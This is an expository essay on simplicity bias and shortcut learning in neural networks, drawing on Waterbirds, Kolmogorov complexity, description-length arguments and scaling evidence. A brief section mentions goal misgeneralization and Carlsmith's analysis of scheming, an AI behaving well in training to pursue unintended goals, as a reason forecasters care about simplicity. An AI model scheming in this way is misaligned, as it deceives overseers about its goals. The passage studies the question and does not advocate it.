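# How larger models can rely less on shortcuts yet prefer simpler hypotheses

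## Shortcuts, simplicity bias and the apparent conflict

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, an algorithm gives the network examples with known answers and changes the parameters a little at a time so that the network answers correctly more often. Many different rules would usually give the right answers on the same training examples, and the network may not learn the one its designers intended.

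Researchers have reported that larger networks appear to favour simple rules more strongly than smaller ones do. They have also reported that larger networks with broad pretraining rely less on shortcuts, such as using the background to identify an animal. These findings seem to conflict because shortcuts look like the simplest rules available.

### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an image classification task called Waterbirds. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to classify the bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, pelican or mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on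 land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

The designers want the network to go by the bird's shape and plumage, which are the *intended feature*. The background is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. A *counterexample* is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label, such as a pelican in a bamboo forest. Waterbirds has about 240 counterexamples, 5% of its training set. A *hypothesis* is a rule from inputs to outputs that a trained model might implement. "Waterbird if there is water behind it" is one hypothesis, and "waterbird if it has a seabird's build" is another. A third, "go by the water, except in these 240 pictures", is clumsy but fits the training set perfectly.

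To see which rule a network had learned, Sagawa and colleagues showed each kind of bird on land and on water equally often in the test pictures and scored the four combinations of bird and background separately. A network that used only the background would score 95% on average (weighting each combination by its share of the training set) and 0% on the worst combination. After one pass through the training pictures, ResNet50, a standard image classifier, scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst combination, very close to the pure background rule. After 300 passes, it classified every training picture correctly, including the counterexamples, but on the test pictures it scored 97.3% on average and only 60.0% on the worst combination. The network had learned something about birds, but it had probably also memorized many of the counterexamples.

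Before ResNet50 was trained on the bird pictures, it had already gone through *pretraining*, a first round of training on broad data. Training on the bird pictures was its *fine-tuning*, further training on a particular task. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two-stage routine as the prevalent one for language tasks. A network carries over its *learned representation* from pretraining, meaning the internal features it has acquired and uses to handle new inputs and tasks. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) passed each bird picture through a pretrained network whose parameters they left fixed, then trained a new classifier on the list of numbers that came out. The classifier's only input was therefore the pretrained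 network's features, not the pixels.

### A preference for the simple

Unlike Waterbirds, the toy dataset in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) contains no counterexamples to the shortcut. In its training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort them correctly by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A standard fully connected network learned location, and it dropped to random guessing once the stars and moons moved. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule, so something other than the data must have determined which rule the network learned.

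The usual candidate explanation for shortcut learning is *simplicity bias*, a learner's tendency to choose the less complex of several hypotheses that fit the data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) attribute this bias to the training algorithm. Methods such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting parameters using small batches of examples, tend to find solutions that encode simple functions. On this account, a network relies on water to identify seabirds because detecting water is easier than recognizing a seabird.

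The worry that simplicity bias can go badly wrong owes much to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses synthetic data built so that it is clear which feature is simplest. Each example is a list of numbers, any one of which is enough to determine the label. For one of these numbers, positive examples lie above zero and negative examples below, so a single cut separates them. For each of the others, positive and negative examples alternate in, say, five bands along the line, so separating them takes four cuts. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by this count, which is the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from the feature.

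They then scrambled features to find out which ones a trained network was using. Scrambling replaces a feature's value with one drawn at random from the same distribution, which breaks the feature's link with the label and leaves everything else unchanged. Their score is 1.0 when the network ranks every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. In one experiment, they trained a network with a single hidden layer of 2,000 units on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Scrambling all 249 complex features left the score at 1.0, while scrambling only the simple feature lowered it to 0.5, so the network had ignored the complex features even though they were good predictors of the label.

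Lack of capacity does not explain this. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks with the same number of training examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. Nor did the simple feature have to be the better predictor. In another dataset they added noise to it so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while every complex feature still gave 100%. The networks went by the noisy feature anyway and got about 95% on new examples. They tried networks with one and two hidden layers, of width 100, 200 and 300, and the result hardly moved. (The 95% happens to match how well the background predicts the bird in Waterbirds.)

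The same thing happened with images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four well-known image networks, including ResNet50, used only the digit, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

It is less clear how far this carries over to natural data. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real-world shortcuts are simple, and they call the wider reach of their results a conjecture. The networks trained on the banded data also started from random parameters, without pretraining. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) partly closed the gap in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They point out that "feature" has no rigorous general definition, which is why earlier work had to build features in by hand. They instead test whether a network's output depends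 on only a few directions in the input space, even though the remaining directions would also suffice to classify well. They found this pattern on several real image datasets, including Waterbirds. Their networks had one hidden layer, so these results also provide little evidence about large pretrained systems.

### Where the findings collide

Take these results together with what researchers have found about size, and an awkward argument comes out:

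1. Shortcuts are simpler than intended features.
2. Larger models prefer simpler hypotheses more strongly.
3. So larger models should rely more on shortcuts.
4. Larger pretrained models are found to rely on shortcuts less.

Step 2 rests on work such as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which found that larger versions of GPT-3 gave higher probability to simple number sequences than much smaller versions did. For step 4, *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) reports that larger language models are much less prone to judging two texts by the words they share. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reports that larger pretrained networks do better on the worst combination in Waterbirds. The tension also appears within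 a single survey, by Du and colleagues, which lists simplicity bias among the causes of shortcut learning and small model size as something that makes it worse.

Step 1 is less certain than it looks. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms, defines spurious features (another name for shortcuts) as simpler features that predict the label in training and do not generalize. This makes step 1 true by definition, so it doesn't help identify which measure of simplicity is involved. The paper's experiments are also evidence against treating step 1 as a general rule. They used handwritten digits with an added pixel that predicted the label. The simplicity bias of stochastic gradient descent *helped* while the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the more dominant feature, and did harm only once the pixel was bright. Natural images have no comparable setting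 to adjust. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a boat and its background, and notes that it remains unclear what exactly makes such features easy or difficult to learn.

Step 3 is a sensible inference, and it held in at least one setting. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues gave rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land, extra weight in training and varied the size of the model. On Waterbirds, the lowest error for the worst combination was 26.6%, from a fairly small model that could not fit all its training data. Models large enough to fit everything had errors of at least 42.4%. On a second task, sorting photographs of celebrities by hair colour when hair colour was correlated with gender, the error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to over 60% for the wide ones. They argue that a small model can't memorize all the counterexamples, so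 it has to find a rule that covers them. A large model can rely on the background and memorize the exceptions, and it tends to do so whenever that means memorizing fewer examples in all.

So why does step 3 fail elsewhere? It needs two things that the argument never states.

One assumption is that "simple" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2, but in the evidence so far it doesn't. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces in a boundary between two classes, while Goldblum and colleagues measure the length of the shortest arithmetic expression that produces a sequence of numbers. A rule that is simple by one of these measures may not be simple by the other. There is even less reason to assume that the background rule in a bird task is simple in whatever sense large language models favour.

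Step 1 also compares cues, while step 2 is about whole hypotheses. The background cue is surely simpler than the shape of a bird, at least when both are described in terms of pixels. But the background cue alone gets about 240 training pictures wrong, so a hypothesis based on it needs a list of exceptions to fit the training data. Whether this combined hypothesis is simpler than one based on the bird's shape depends on how many exceptions there are and how much information each one takes to store.

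The other unstated requirement is that nothing else relevant changes with size. Sagawa and colleagues came close to meeting it on Waterbirds. They kept the pretrained network fixed and enlarged only the classifier on top, from one random combination of the network's features to 10,000, and the larger models relied more on the background. In the studies behind step 4, the pretrained network itself grows, and a larger one may learn better features in pretraining. Pham and colleagues found that size helped only pretrained networks. Networks trained from scratch got no worse with size. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the rare combinations of bird and background and Pham and colleagues did not, but the results point to pretraining as a possible explanation.

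If the difference is in pretraining, both requirements may well fail. Over raw pixels, "a lot of blue at the bottom" is a much shorter rule than any rule about a pelican's build. For a network that already has a feature for seabirds, the rule "seabird, therefore waterbird" may be just as short. Marty and colleagues allow for this in a footnote to their theory, which says that the length of a hypothesis's description depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have prior knowledge about the task built into it. Steps 1 and 2 could then both be true, each in its own sense of "simple", and step 3 would still not follow.

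### Why forecasters care

People already use simplicity to predict what large systems will learn, and not only in image classification. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about agents trained by reward, conjectures that an agent will generally learn the simpler of several goals that fit its training. It describes a simulated agent that first chopped down trees indiscriminately and only later learned to chop when more than six were left. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes what will drive the decisions of highly capable systems as one of the most important questions.

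Simplicity also comes up in the debate over scheming, which means behaving well in training to advance goals that the training did not intend. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) compares the simplest goal that would motivate a schemer with the goal that the training specifies. He notes that the specified goal might be as plain as collecting gold coins, though people often assume it is complicated because human values are. To say which goal is simpler, and by how much, a forecaster needs a measure of simplicity that applies to goals inside a large pretrained model. A measure taken over pixels or number sequences may rank them quite differently.

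## What it means to call a hypothesis simple

A measure that counts the straight pieces in a boundary, or the length of an arithmetic expression, uses a set of building blocks, and a rule is simple by that measure if it can be built from few of them. Even Kolmogorov complexity, the most general candidate, depends on a choice of building blocks.

### The shortest program depends on the language

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, in a fixed programming language. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than a copy of the flips. Goldblum and colleagues note that the chance that a random string has a program at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k). Fewer than one random string in 500,000 therefore has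 a program even 20 bits shorter. For a hypothesis h, K(h) is the length of the shortest program that takes an input, such as a picture, and outputs the label that h gives it. No general procedure can compute K, so researchers find some short program and use its length as an upper limit on K.

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c, which depends on A and B but not on x, such that

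|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, meaning an A program that runs B programs. Putting it in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x. So K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most roughly the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works with A and B swapped.

For a file of 5 million bits, a constant of 1,000 bits hardly matters. But when competing hypotheses are short, the constant can decide which one counts as simpler. Suppose c is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, which is rather short for an interpreter. Suppose also that language A has a built-in command for the colour of a region, and language B has one for types of bird. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

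| Rule | Bits in language A | Bits in language B |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 40 | 300 |
| Go by the bird's shape | 900 | 30 |

The rules' lengths change by 260 and 870 bits between the languages, both within the theorem's limit of c, here 1,000 bits. The background rule is simpler by 860 bits in A, but the shape rule is simpler by 270 bits in B. The theorem guarantees the same order in both languages only if the gap in one of them is more than 2c, or 2,000 bits.

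The philosophical paper *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) concludes that whether an individual hypothesis is simple depends on how hypotheses are encoded. Counting parameters doesn't solve this problem. A classifier that labels a point x by the sign of sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, yet for any n there are n points that it can label in every possible way, given the right α.

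*Conditional complexity* makes the reference point explicit. K(h | R) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h given R as input, without counting the length of R. If R has nothing to do with h, K(h | R) is about the same as K(h). If R contains h, it is close to zero. A rule can therefore have a short description given R and a long one from scratch, but only if R itself takes many bits to describe. In the bird example, *raw-input complexity* is the description length of a rule stated over pixels, and *representation-relative complexity* is K(h | R) with a model's learned representation as R.

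### Paying for the rule and for its exceptions

K(h) takes no account of whether h fits the data. *Description length*, the number of bits it takes to state something in a given code, puts simplicity and fit on one scale. Imagine a sender who wants to transmit the labels of a dataset D to a receiver who already has the inputs. In a *two-part code*, the sender transmits a model M and then the labels with the model's help:

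L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to encode the labels given the model. If the model assigns probability p to the correct label, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.074 bits at p = 0.95 and 4.32 bits at p = 0.05.

We can use this to measure the hypothesis that follows the background except in about 240 Waterbirds pictures. Suppose the background rule gives probability 0.95 to the label that matches the background. Encoding the labels then takes 0.074 bits for each of the roughly 4,555 ordinary pictures and 4.32 bits for each counterexample, or about 1,370 bits in all. A shape rule that got every label right would need almost no bits for the labels, so its total is shorter whenever its own description is less than about 1,370 bits longer than the background rule's. In the invented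 language A the gap was 860 bits, so the shape rule would have the shorter total there despite being the longer rule. With a fifth as many pictures in the same proportions, the background rule would need only about 275 bits for the labels and would have the shorter total.

For a neural network L(M) is awkward. Writing out millions of parameters takes far more bits than the labels do, and nobody knows the shortest way to write them. The *prequential code* avoids the problem by never sending the model. Sender and receiver start with identical copies of a network and agree on a training algorithm. The sender encodes the first label using the network's current probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on that example in exactly the same way. They then go on to the second label. The *prequential code length* is the total:

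Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n,

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network after training on the first i − 1 examples. By the end the receiver has an exact copy of the trained network, although the sender transmitted only labels.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract from this total what the labels would cost under the final network:

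excess = prequential code length − n × (final network's average loss on new examples, in bits).

Comparison with the two-part code shows why the excess works as a description length for the model. In the two-part code, subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels given the model leaves the bits that describe the model. In the prequential code, the subtracted term is roughly the number of bits the final network would still need to encode the labels. The remaining bits are those the receiver used to get from the starting network to the final one.

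In a small case, a learner starts with sixteen equally probable candidate rules and sees five examples, each with one of two possible labels. At each of the first four examples, half of the surviving rules predict the correct label and the learner discards the others, so the loss on each label is 1 bit. After four examples only one rule is left, so the loss on the fifth label is zero. The total loss is 4 bits and the final loss is zero, so the excess is 4 bits, which is exactly the number of bits needed to pick one rule out of sixteen.

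A second learner sees the same examples and has the same sixteen rules, but it starts with probability 1/2 on the right rule and 1/30 on each of the other fifteen. Before the first example, the eight rules that predict the correct label have probability 1/2 + 7/30 = 22/30, so encoding the label takes −log₂(22/30) = 0.45 bits. The values for the later labels are calculated in the same way. A third column shows a learner whose labels are coin flips, so it never does better than 1/2.

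| Bits paid | Sixteen equal rules | Head start for the right rule | Coin-flip labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Example 4 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Example 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prequential total | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Five times the final loss | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Excess | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first two learners arrive at the same rule from the same data, but the rule's description length is 4 bits for one and 1 bit for the other. These lengths differ only because the learners had different starting points.

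Donoway and colleagues point out that in real networks the excess depends on the training algorithm as well as the starting network, and that the order of the examples adds noise. The excess can even turn negative if training continues so long that the network gets worse on new examples. They regard the dependence on the algorithm as a merit, because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. But this dependence also means that the excess is not a property of the rule alone.

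### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trains networks on pictures in which several cues predict the label equally well. The pictures show simple figures, such as triangles, squares and ellipses, on a black background. All pictures with a given label share, for example, the same colour, shape, scale and orientation. The test pictures mix these cues, so a small blue triangle might belong to class 1 by scale, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour. The class the network predicts shows which cue it uses.

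All three kinds of network relied on colour far more than on any other cue, with close to 100% accuracy when their answers were scored by colour. For a fully connected network and a vision transformer (the design behind most language models, adapted to images), the score for every other cue was 33.3%, which is chance with three classes. ResNet20, a small image classifier, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was much the same across ten random starting points. When colour was left out, scale became the top cue.

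To explain the order, they estimated each cue's Kolmogorov complexity, defined as the complexity of the simplest function that reproduces the cue's labels on the training set. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so they varied the width of a ResNet20 and used the number of parameters it needed to memorize the labels with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and no network they tried memorized it fully. This order matches ResNet20's preferences. Their explanation draws on earlier theory, in which the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce a given function has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially as the function's complexity grows. Simple functions would then fill more of the space of possible networks, and training would be more likely to end up at one.

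The match is suggestive, but less independent than it looks, because complexity is measured with a ResNet20, which is also one of the networks whose preferences it has to explain. Finding that ResNet20 needs few parameters to learn colour is close to finding that it tends to learn colour. Results from the other two networks support ranking colour first but give little evidence about the order of the remaining cues. Scimeca and colleagues also measured how far they could push a network's parameters away from a solution based on one cue before retraining led it to another. By this measure shape ranked above scale, the reverse of their order by parameter count.

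The ranking also depends on starting from pixels. A program generated these pictures from a list of settings for shape, scale, orientation and position, and the researchers added colour to the list. Given that list, a program that reads off the orientation is about as short as one that reads off the colour. So the four cues differ greatly in complexity when computed from pixels, but hardly at all when read from the settings.

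### Turning statements into questions

English question formation is a harder case because people disagree about which rule is the simple one. To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, you move the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. When a sentence has two auxiliaries, the rule could be linear, moving the first auxiliary, or hierarchical, moving the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

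The linear rule looks much simpler for a single sentence, since it needs no analysis of clauses. Early results fitted this view. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, found that transformers strongly preferred the linear rule when the training data allowed both rules. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that the outcome depends on what the network has to predict. They trained small transformers from scratch on ambiguous examples and tested them on sentences where only the hierarchical rule works. Networks that had to predict every word of the statement and the question chose the right auxiliary about 75% of the time on average, and some runs reached 100%. Networks that only had to name the auxiliary mostly failed. Both tasks used the same sentences and rules, but predicting every word gave the network more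 to encode.

Their explanation is that the hierarchical rule can give a shorter description of a whole corpus. They tested this on a related task, in which a verb has to agree with its subject ("my zebra by the yaks swims"), while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun. They wrote grammars that generate the training sentences and scored each grammar on its complexity and its fit to the sentences. These scores are log-probabilities, and with the signs reversed they are the lengths of the two parts of a two-part code. The table gives these lengths in logarithmic units, for a varied corpus with 120 sentence types and a narrow one with 12.

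| Grammar | 120 types: grammar + data | Total | 12 types: grammar + data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 + 639 | **1,006** | 169 + 34 | 203 |
| Linear | 619 + 616 | 1,235 | 190 + 30 | 220 |
| List of memorized types | 4,567 + 574 | 5,141 | 281 + 30 | 311 |
| Any word class after any other | 58 + 2,297 | 2,355 | 51 + 121 | **172** |

On the varied corpus, the hierarchical grammar wins because it is much shorter than the linear one, though the linear one fits the data slightly better. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use it for both subjects and objects, whereas a linear grammar has to describe it separately in each position. On the narrow corpus, a grammar with almost no structure wins, and the hierarchical grammar's lead over the linear one shrinks to 17. In line with these results, the transformers generalized hierarchically after training on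 the varied corpus and showed no preference between the two rules after training on the narrow one.

This is a correlation across two corpora, with grammars that the researchers wrote by hand. The score also depends on the choice of code, which penalizes each grammatical category and each rule. Ahuja and colleagues tried 49 combinations of these penalties, and the hierarchical grammar scored better than the linear one on the varied corpus every time. An automated search for smaller grammars gave similar results, so the choice of code probably doesn't explain them.

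Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found which training sentences lead networks to learn the hierarchical rule for forming questions. The training data contains statements that the network turns into questions and statements that it merely copies, and they varied only the copied statements. The sentences that mattered have centre embedding, where a clause interrupts the main clause between subject and verb, as "who doesn't sing" does in the walrus sentence. None of their 50 training runs learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements had no centre embedding, but the networks strongly favoured the rule when all of the copied statements had it.

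Copying a sentence doesn't require moving an auxiliary, so the copied sentences carry no direct information about how to form questions. In terms of conditional complexity, the obvious reading is that the network needs something like clause structure to predict them efficiently. Once it has that structure, "move the main clause's auxiliary" is a short rule. Neither paper measures this conditional length. This reading would also explain why the two papers describe the same rule differently. Qin and colleagues treat the hierarchical rule as a complex one that models learn from complex data, while Ahuja and colleagues argue that it belongs to the simpler explanation of the data.

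The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the centre-embedded copying examples had fewer than five distinct structures, the networks memorized the ones they had seen. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule, and in between, many runs swung back and forth during training. All the networks were small (about 18 million parameters for question formation) and had no pretraining, so any advantage the hierarchical rule had must have come from the corpus or the training method.

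### Functions, features, datasets and weights

Much confusion about simplicity comes from not saying whether it describes a function or a feature. The complexity of a *function* is the length of the shortest program that gives its output for every input. The complexity of a *feature* measures only the cue that a function uses, so a rule based on an image's background, with a long list of exceptions, is a complicated function of a simple feature.

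The complexity of a *dataset* is the length of the shortest program that outputs all its labels when given its inputs. Any model gives an upper limit on this length through the two-part code. Goldblum and colleagues used this to show that the labels in many ordinary datasets have short descriptions. They compressed trained networks and added the bits needed for the labels that the networks got wrong or were unsure of. On most of the datasets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of the labels. Random labels can't be shortened this way, so any function that fits them perfectly must be about as complex as the list.

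A network's *weights* (its parameters) are distinct from the function it computes. Reordering the hidden units changes the list of weights but not the function, and a network with a billion weights can compute something trivial. A larger model can therefore compute a simpler function than a smaller one. One set of weights can also contain more than one rule. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training a question-forming transformer partway through, when it got 30% of the hard test sentences right. Switching off some of its 48 attention heads (components that move information between words) left a smaller network that got 100% right. Switching off a different selection left one that followed the linear rule and got 0% right, while still doing perfectly on sentences of the training kind.

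### Does simplicity help everywhere or only in places?

Even if researchers agreed on a measure of complexity and showed that networks prefer hypotheses that score low on it, they would still need a reason to expect those hypotheses to be right about new cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that much recent work doesn't give one. That work tries to explain benign interpolation, in which a network fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still does well on new data. A popular explanation is that training picks the simplest of the many functions that fit, and that simple functions generalize. Its defenders often present it as an application of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation.

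Classical learning theory has a theorem about the simplicity of *classes* of hypotheses. If a class isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data the error on the training set is probably close to the error on new data. This doesn't require the world or the individual hypotheses to be simple. A class of ten very complicated rules is still inflexible, so the guarantee holds for it. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, because they can fit random labels. The newer explanation relies on the simplicity of individual functions instead, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to low error on new data. In their view, the word "simplicity" stands in for the missing theorem and makes a substantive assumption look like sound method.

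There is an apparent counterexample in the work of Goldblum and colleagues, who use a bound that does involve the complexity of a single hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples and K is a version of Kolmogorov complexity that is slightly longer than the usual one. Take 50,000 examples. If h has a description of 10,000 bits, the square root is about 0.26. In a language where the same h takes 500,000 bits, it is about 1.9, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. The bound is true in both languages, as long as one fixes the language before seeing the data. Whether it says anything useful depends on whether the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same reply to bounds of this type, and it seems right.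 The choice of language is part of the assumption.

One could defend the assumption globally, by claiming that the world is simple or that preferring simple laws is a basic principle of all inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg and colleagues find it hard to believe such a general claim about the world. They also note that the success of machine learning can't be used as evidence that the world is simple, because that success is what needs explaining. A more modest idea is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The local alternative is to ask which preferences suit the data in each domain. For example, images have statistical regularities that deep networks may be well suited to exploit. Other work they cite reports that the bias of standard networks is close to ideal for images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

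Goldblum and colleagues have evidence for a bias that helps more broadly. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The networks still generalized well enough for the bound to give a meaningful guarantee. This doesn't contradict the local view, because a bias can beat guessing in many domains without being the best one in most of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues, whose paper is a preliminary version, don't commit to any of these answers.

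The whole debate is about new data from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut such as the Waterbirds background still works well. So a proof that simple functions generalize to such data would not give us reason to expect a network to rely on the bird rather than the background.

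## Evidence that larger models prefer lower-complexity hypotheses

The claim that larger models prefer simpler hypotheses is about how networks behave, so researchers can test it whether or not simple rules tend to be true. The test needs a measure of complexity and models that differ in size but little else. Getting such models has proved harder than finding a measure of complexity.

### Number sequences and GPT-3

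In the best-known test, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020. They wrote arithmetic formulas as trees. Each leaf is either the number 2 or the index i, which counts positions in the sequence from zero, and each branching point is an addition, a multiplication or an integer division. The tree for (2 + i) × i, for example, produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The researchers enumerated the trees up to a depth of 7 and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a tree that produces it. The tree language has no loops or conditions, and most programs have no equivalent in it. Adding a constant for describing the language turns this measure into an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity.

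They then gave the sequences to GPT-3 one decimal digit at a time and cut each sequence off at 30 digits, because every extra digit lowers the probability of the whole. The models assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences as complexity rose, whereas a model with no preference would assign the same probability at every level of complexity. This is close to the Solomonoff prior, an idealized scheme for prediction in which each extra bit in a sequence's shortest program roughly halves the sequence's probability. Davinci, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions such as Ada did, and the exponential decline was especially clear in the larger versions.

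Davinci's advantage on simple sequences may only show that it is a better predictor. The probability a model gives a sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives each digit, based on the digits before it. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model guesses the first ten digits at random, with probability 0.1 each, then picks up the rule and gives every later digit probability 0.9. It needs about 36 bits to encode the 30 digits. A second model that picks up the rule after five digits needs about 20 bits, so it gives the sequence about 59,000 times as much probability. The second model has no special preference for simple rules; it just recognizes this one sooner. Larger versions of GPT-3 did become confident sooner as the sequences went on.

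The decline with complexity is better evidence, but better prediction could produce it too. A model too weak to recognize any rule would give all the sequences about the same low probability, so its line would be nearly flat. As models improve, they will probably recognize the easiest rules first, and the line will tilt downward. A larger model can also give more probability to simple rules without taking any from complicated ones. There are 10^30 strings of 30 digits, and the trees produce a tiny fraction of them, so a model can raise the probability of every sequence on the list by lowering the probability of strings that no tree produces.

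### Before and after pretraining

Goldblum and colleagues also ran a test that separates the effect of size from that of learning, using GPT-2, an earlier and smaller family of language models. They compared pretrained versions with untrained ones, whose parameters were still random. The models generated sequences of only two tokens (the units of text that language models read and write), written here as 0 and 1. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0, 0, 0, … has complexity 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, … has complexity 2.

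They first had untrained models generate a million sequences of length 10, drawing new random parameters for each one. These models produced repetitive sequences exponentially more often than irregular ones, so some preference for simplicity exists before training. They then generated 100,000 sequences of length 100 from each kind of model. Sequences drawn uniformly at random had a mean complexity of 98.36, and the models' means were as follows.

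| GPT-2 version | Random parameters | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Before pretraining, all three versions are about 0.4 below the random sequences, a gap that is statistically clear only because the samples are so large. After pretraining, the gap is about a hundred times as wide and grows with model size. The untrained networks provide the only comparison here that holds learning constant, and among them, larger networks of the same design have no stronger preference for simple sequences. The effect of size appears only after the networks have learned from text, and a larger network can learn more from the same text. These results are consistent with the claim that larger *pretrained* models prefer simpler sequences, but they suggest that the preference grows because of what the models have learned, and that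 parameter count alone does little.

The measure is also crude. A sequence of ninety-nine zeros followed by a 1 has the maximum complexity of 100, although a very short program would print it. A mean of 46 might come from a mixture in which about half the sequences repeat one token to the end and the rest are close to random. Goldblum and colleagues note that language models are known for getting stuck in such loops, and they see looping as an instance of the general preference for low complexity. Even if they are right, a tendency to loop may not be strong evidence of which rule a network would learn from labelled examples.

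### Two continuations of the same series

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a choice between hypotheses. Time series foundation models are pretrained on many series of numbers, such as electricity use or traffic, and then forecast new series without further training. The paper mainly tests Chronos, which converts the numbers into tokens and predicts the next token as a language model does. It therefore assigns a probability to any continuation of a series.

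Their first test resembles the one with GPT-3. The context is a straight line or a single wave, and the true continuation carries on in the same way, sometimes with extra waves added. Complexity is the number of bits needed to specify the frequency, amplitude and phase of each extra wave. If those take 3, 4 and 4 bits, one extra wave takes 11 bits and two take 22. They recorded the average probability that models of different sizes gave to the continuation at each level of complexity.

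The second test compares two continuations of the same context, a simple one that carries on the line or wave and a complex one that adds waves to it. A model scores a win for simplicity when it gives the simple continuation more probability, and half a win when the two are practically tied. The gap in complexity between the continuations varies from trial to trial. Large Chronos models favored the simple continuation more consistently than smaller ones.

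Fixing the context matters because of Bayes' rule. Let S be the simple rule, C the complex one and x the context. Then

P(S | x) / P(C | x) = [P(x | S) / P(x | C)] × [P(S) / P(C)].

If both rules account for the context equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the model's odds between the rules equal its prior odds, meaning its preference before seeing the evidence. Simplicity bias is supposed to be this prior preference. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, a gap of 3 bits would give odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the simpler rule. The GPT-3 test compares sequences that differ in many ways besides complexity, such as how large the numbers get and how familiar the sequence is. Yu and colleagues put both continuations on the same scale and kept the strength of the added waves about the same regardless of their complexity in bits.

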